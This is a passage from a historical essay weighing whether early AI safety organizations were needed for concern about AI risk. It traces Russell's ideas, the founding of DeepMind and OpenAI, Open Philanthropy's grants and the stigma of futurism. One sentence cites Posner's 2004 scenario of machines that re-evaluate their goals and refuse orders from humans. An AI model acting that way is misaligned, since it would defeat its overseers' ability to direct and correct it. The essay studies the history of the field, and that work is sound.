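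*AI and Uncertainty* dates Russell's main technical idea to an evening on the Paris Metro in 2014. He concluded that engineers should not give a machine a fixed objective, and that it should instead remain uncertain about what people want and learn more from them. In 2001, Yudkowsky had wanted a machine that could correct its makers' mistakes, and Russell had discussed Yudkowsky's work in print by 2010. Russell may have drawn on that reading, or both men may have seen the same fault in fixed goals independently.

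Younger organizations then helped publicize Russell's views. He lectured at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in May 2015, and the Future of Life Institute promoted the talk. In *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, Krakovna (2015) reproduced Russell's summary, in which he acknowledged that some in mainstream AI dismissed the risk.

The founding organizations therefore seem to have helped Russell's advocacy but been unnecessary for his concern. His letters and drafts from 2010 to 2014 would be better evidence than later profiles, and might show whether he returned to the question because of his reading or because of advances in AI.

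### DeepMind and OpenAI

The organizations' influence is easier to see in two of the companies that built advanced AI. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. Peter Thiel, whom Timelines Wiki names with Tallinn as a key funder of the early AI safety organizations, became one of DeepMind's first investors.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, with support from Musk and Sam Altman. Musk had already recommended Bostrom's book and paid for safety research, and Altman had praised the book on his blog in February 2015. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding when few investors would consider the idea, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

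Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but less so about DeepMind. His remark was also partly a taunt, because he credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone to speed up a technology that Yudkowsky wanted to stop. His 2015 blog post is better evidence, since he wrote it before he had a company to defend. It shows that he had read and admired the book, but it doesn't show that he would have stayed out of AI without it.

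The strongest argument that the founding organizations were necessary is that they may have helped bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence. This also makes their influence harder to separate from the effect of changed conditions. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much to change researchers' expectations, so if the founding organizations helped create OpenAI, they also helped create the conditions that later made their argument persuasive. But they had no known part in the image-recognition result of 2012, and large companies were already investing heavily in neural networks. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, systems like ChatGPT would probably still have arrived, but later.

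Early pitches to investors and letters between the founders at both companies could show whether the founders offered safety as a reason to start a company or added it to a plan they already had.

### Whether progress would have been enough

The advocates may only have sped up something that progress in AI would have caused anyway. An expert took this view in a commentary printed with Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, writing that "no one need cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join the work over time, mostly for happy reasons.

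Researchers would evidently have discussed machine ethics without either founding organization. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop proposed a theory of "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, AAAI held a symposium on the subject in 2005, and Oxford University Press published the book *Moral Machines* in 2008. But this work was mainly about how to give machines moral rules, so it does not show that researchers would have studied how people might lose control of machines.

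The case of the legal scholar Richard Posner is a closer test. In *Catastrophe* (2004) he considered machines that re-evaluate their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". The Singularity Institute's successor later judged his analysis apparently independent of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Posner was famous and covered AI at some length, yet no research programme seems to have come from his book. That fits the explanation that credits entrepreneurs, although the reason may instead be that machines were still weak in 2004. Weak machines may also explain Michie's failure.

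Money is the organizations' hardest contribution to replace. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, first wrote about the Singularity Institute as a critic. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and conceded that its complaints about the institute's past competence were correct. Karnofsky later helped to lead Open Philanthropy, which made AI safety a priority in 2016 and in 2017 granted $3.75 million to the renamed institute and $30 million to OpenAI.

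The institute had put its argument in front of a major funder without convincing him that it was the best place to spend the money. A funder who had never met its staff might have reached the same view after 2012, but no comparable donor is known to have done so. One could investigate how much time the advocates saved by asking early safety researchers who paid for their papers and what first drew them to the work. If many had no link to either organization, directly or through a funder, the field would probably have emerged anyway within a few years as AI progressed.

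Starting the research even a few years earlier could matter a great deal, because research on controlling a machine is useful only if it is ready before the machine is built. Advocates who only made the work happen sooner may therefore have done the most valuable part of their job.

### The price of futurist company

The founders may also have delayed recognition by making the subject look disreputable. Timelines Wiki describes AI safety work from 2000 to 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. The Singularity Institute shared the word "singularity" with Kurzweil. The AAAI panel discussed his predictions of utopia alongside films about robot uprisings.

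Even people who worried about human extinction could be put off by the futurists. Burden notes that the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", and later compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Rees afterwards helped found the Cambridge centre where Russell lectured, so he objected to the futurists and not to the study of catastrophe.

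The Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and sold the brand around the time mainstream interest in AI risk began to grow. The timing would fit the idea that the association had held back interest, but deep learning took off in the same years. The association also can't explain the silence before 2000, when Fredkin's colleagues at MIT told him to keep quiet even though he had no connection to a futurist institute.

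An experiment could separate the effect of the argument from that of its source. AI researchers would read the same summary of Omohundro's paper, but half would be told that it came from a university computer scientist and half that it came from a futurist institute. If the second group rated the argument much lower, the founders' reputation probably reduced their academic readership. Running the experiment today would only partly settle what happened in 2009, because researchers now know the argument from many other places.
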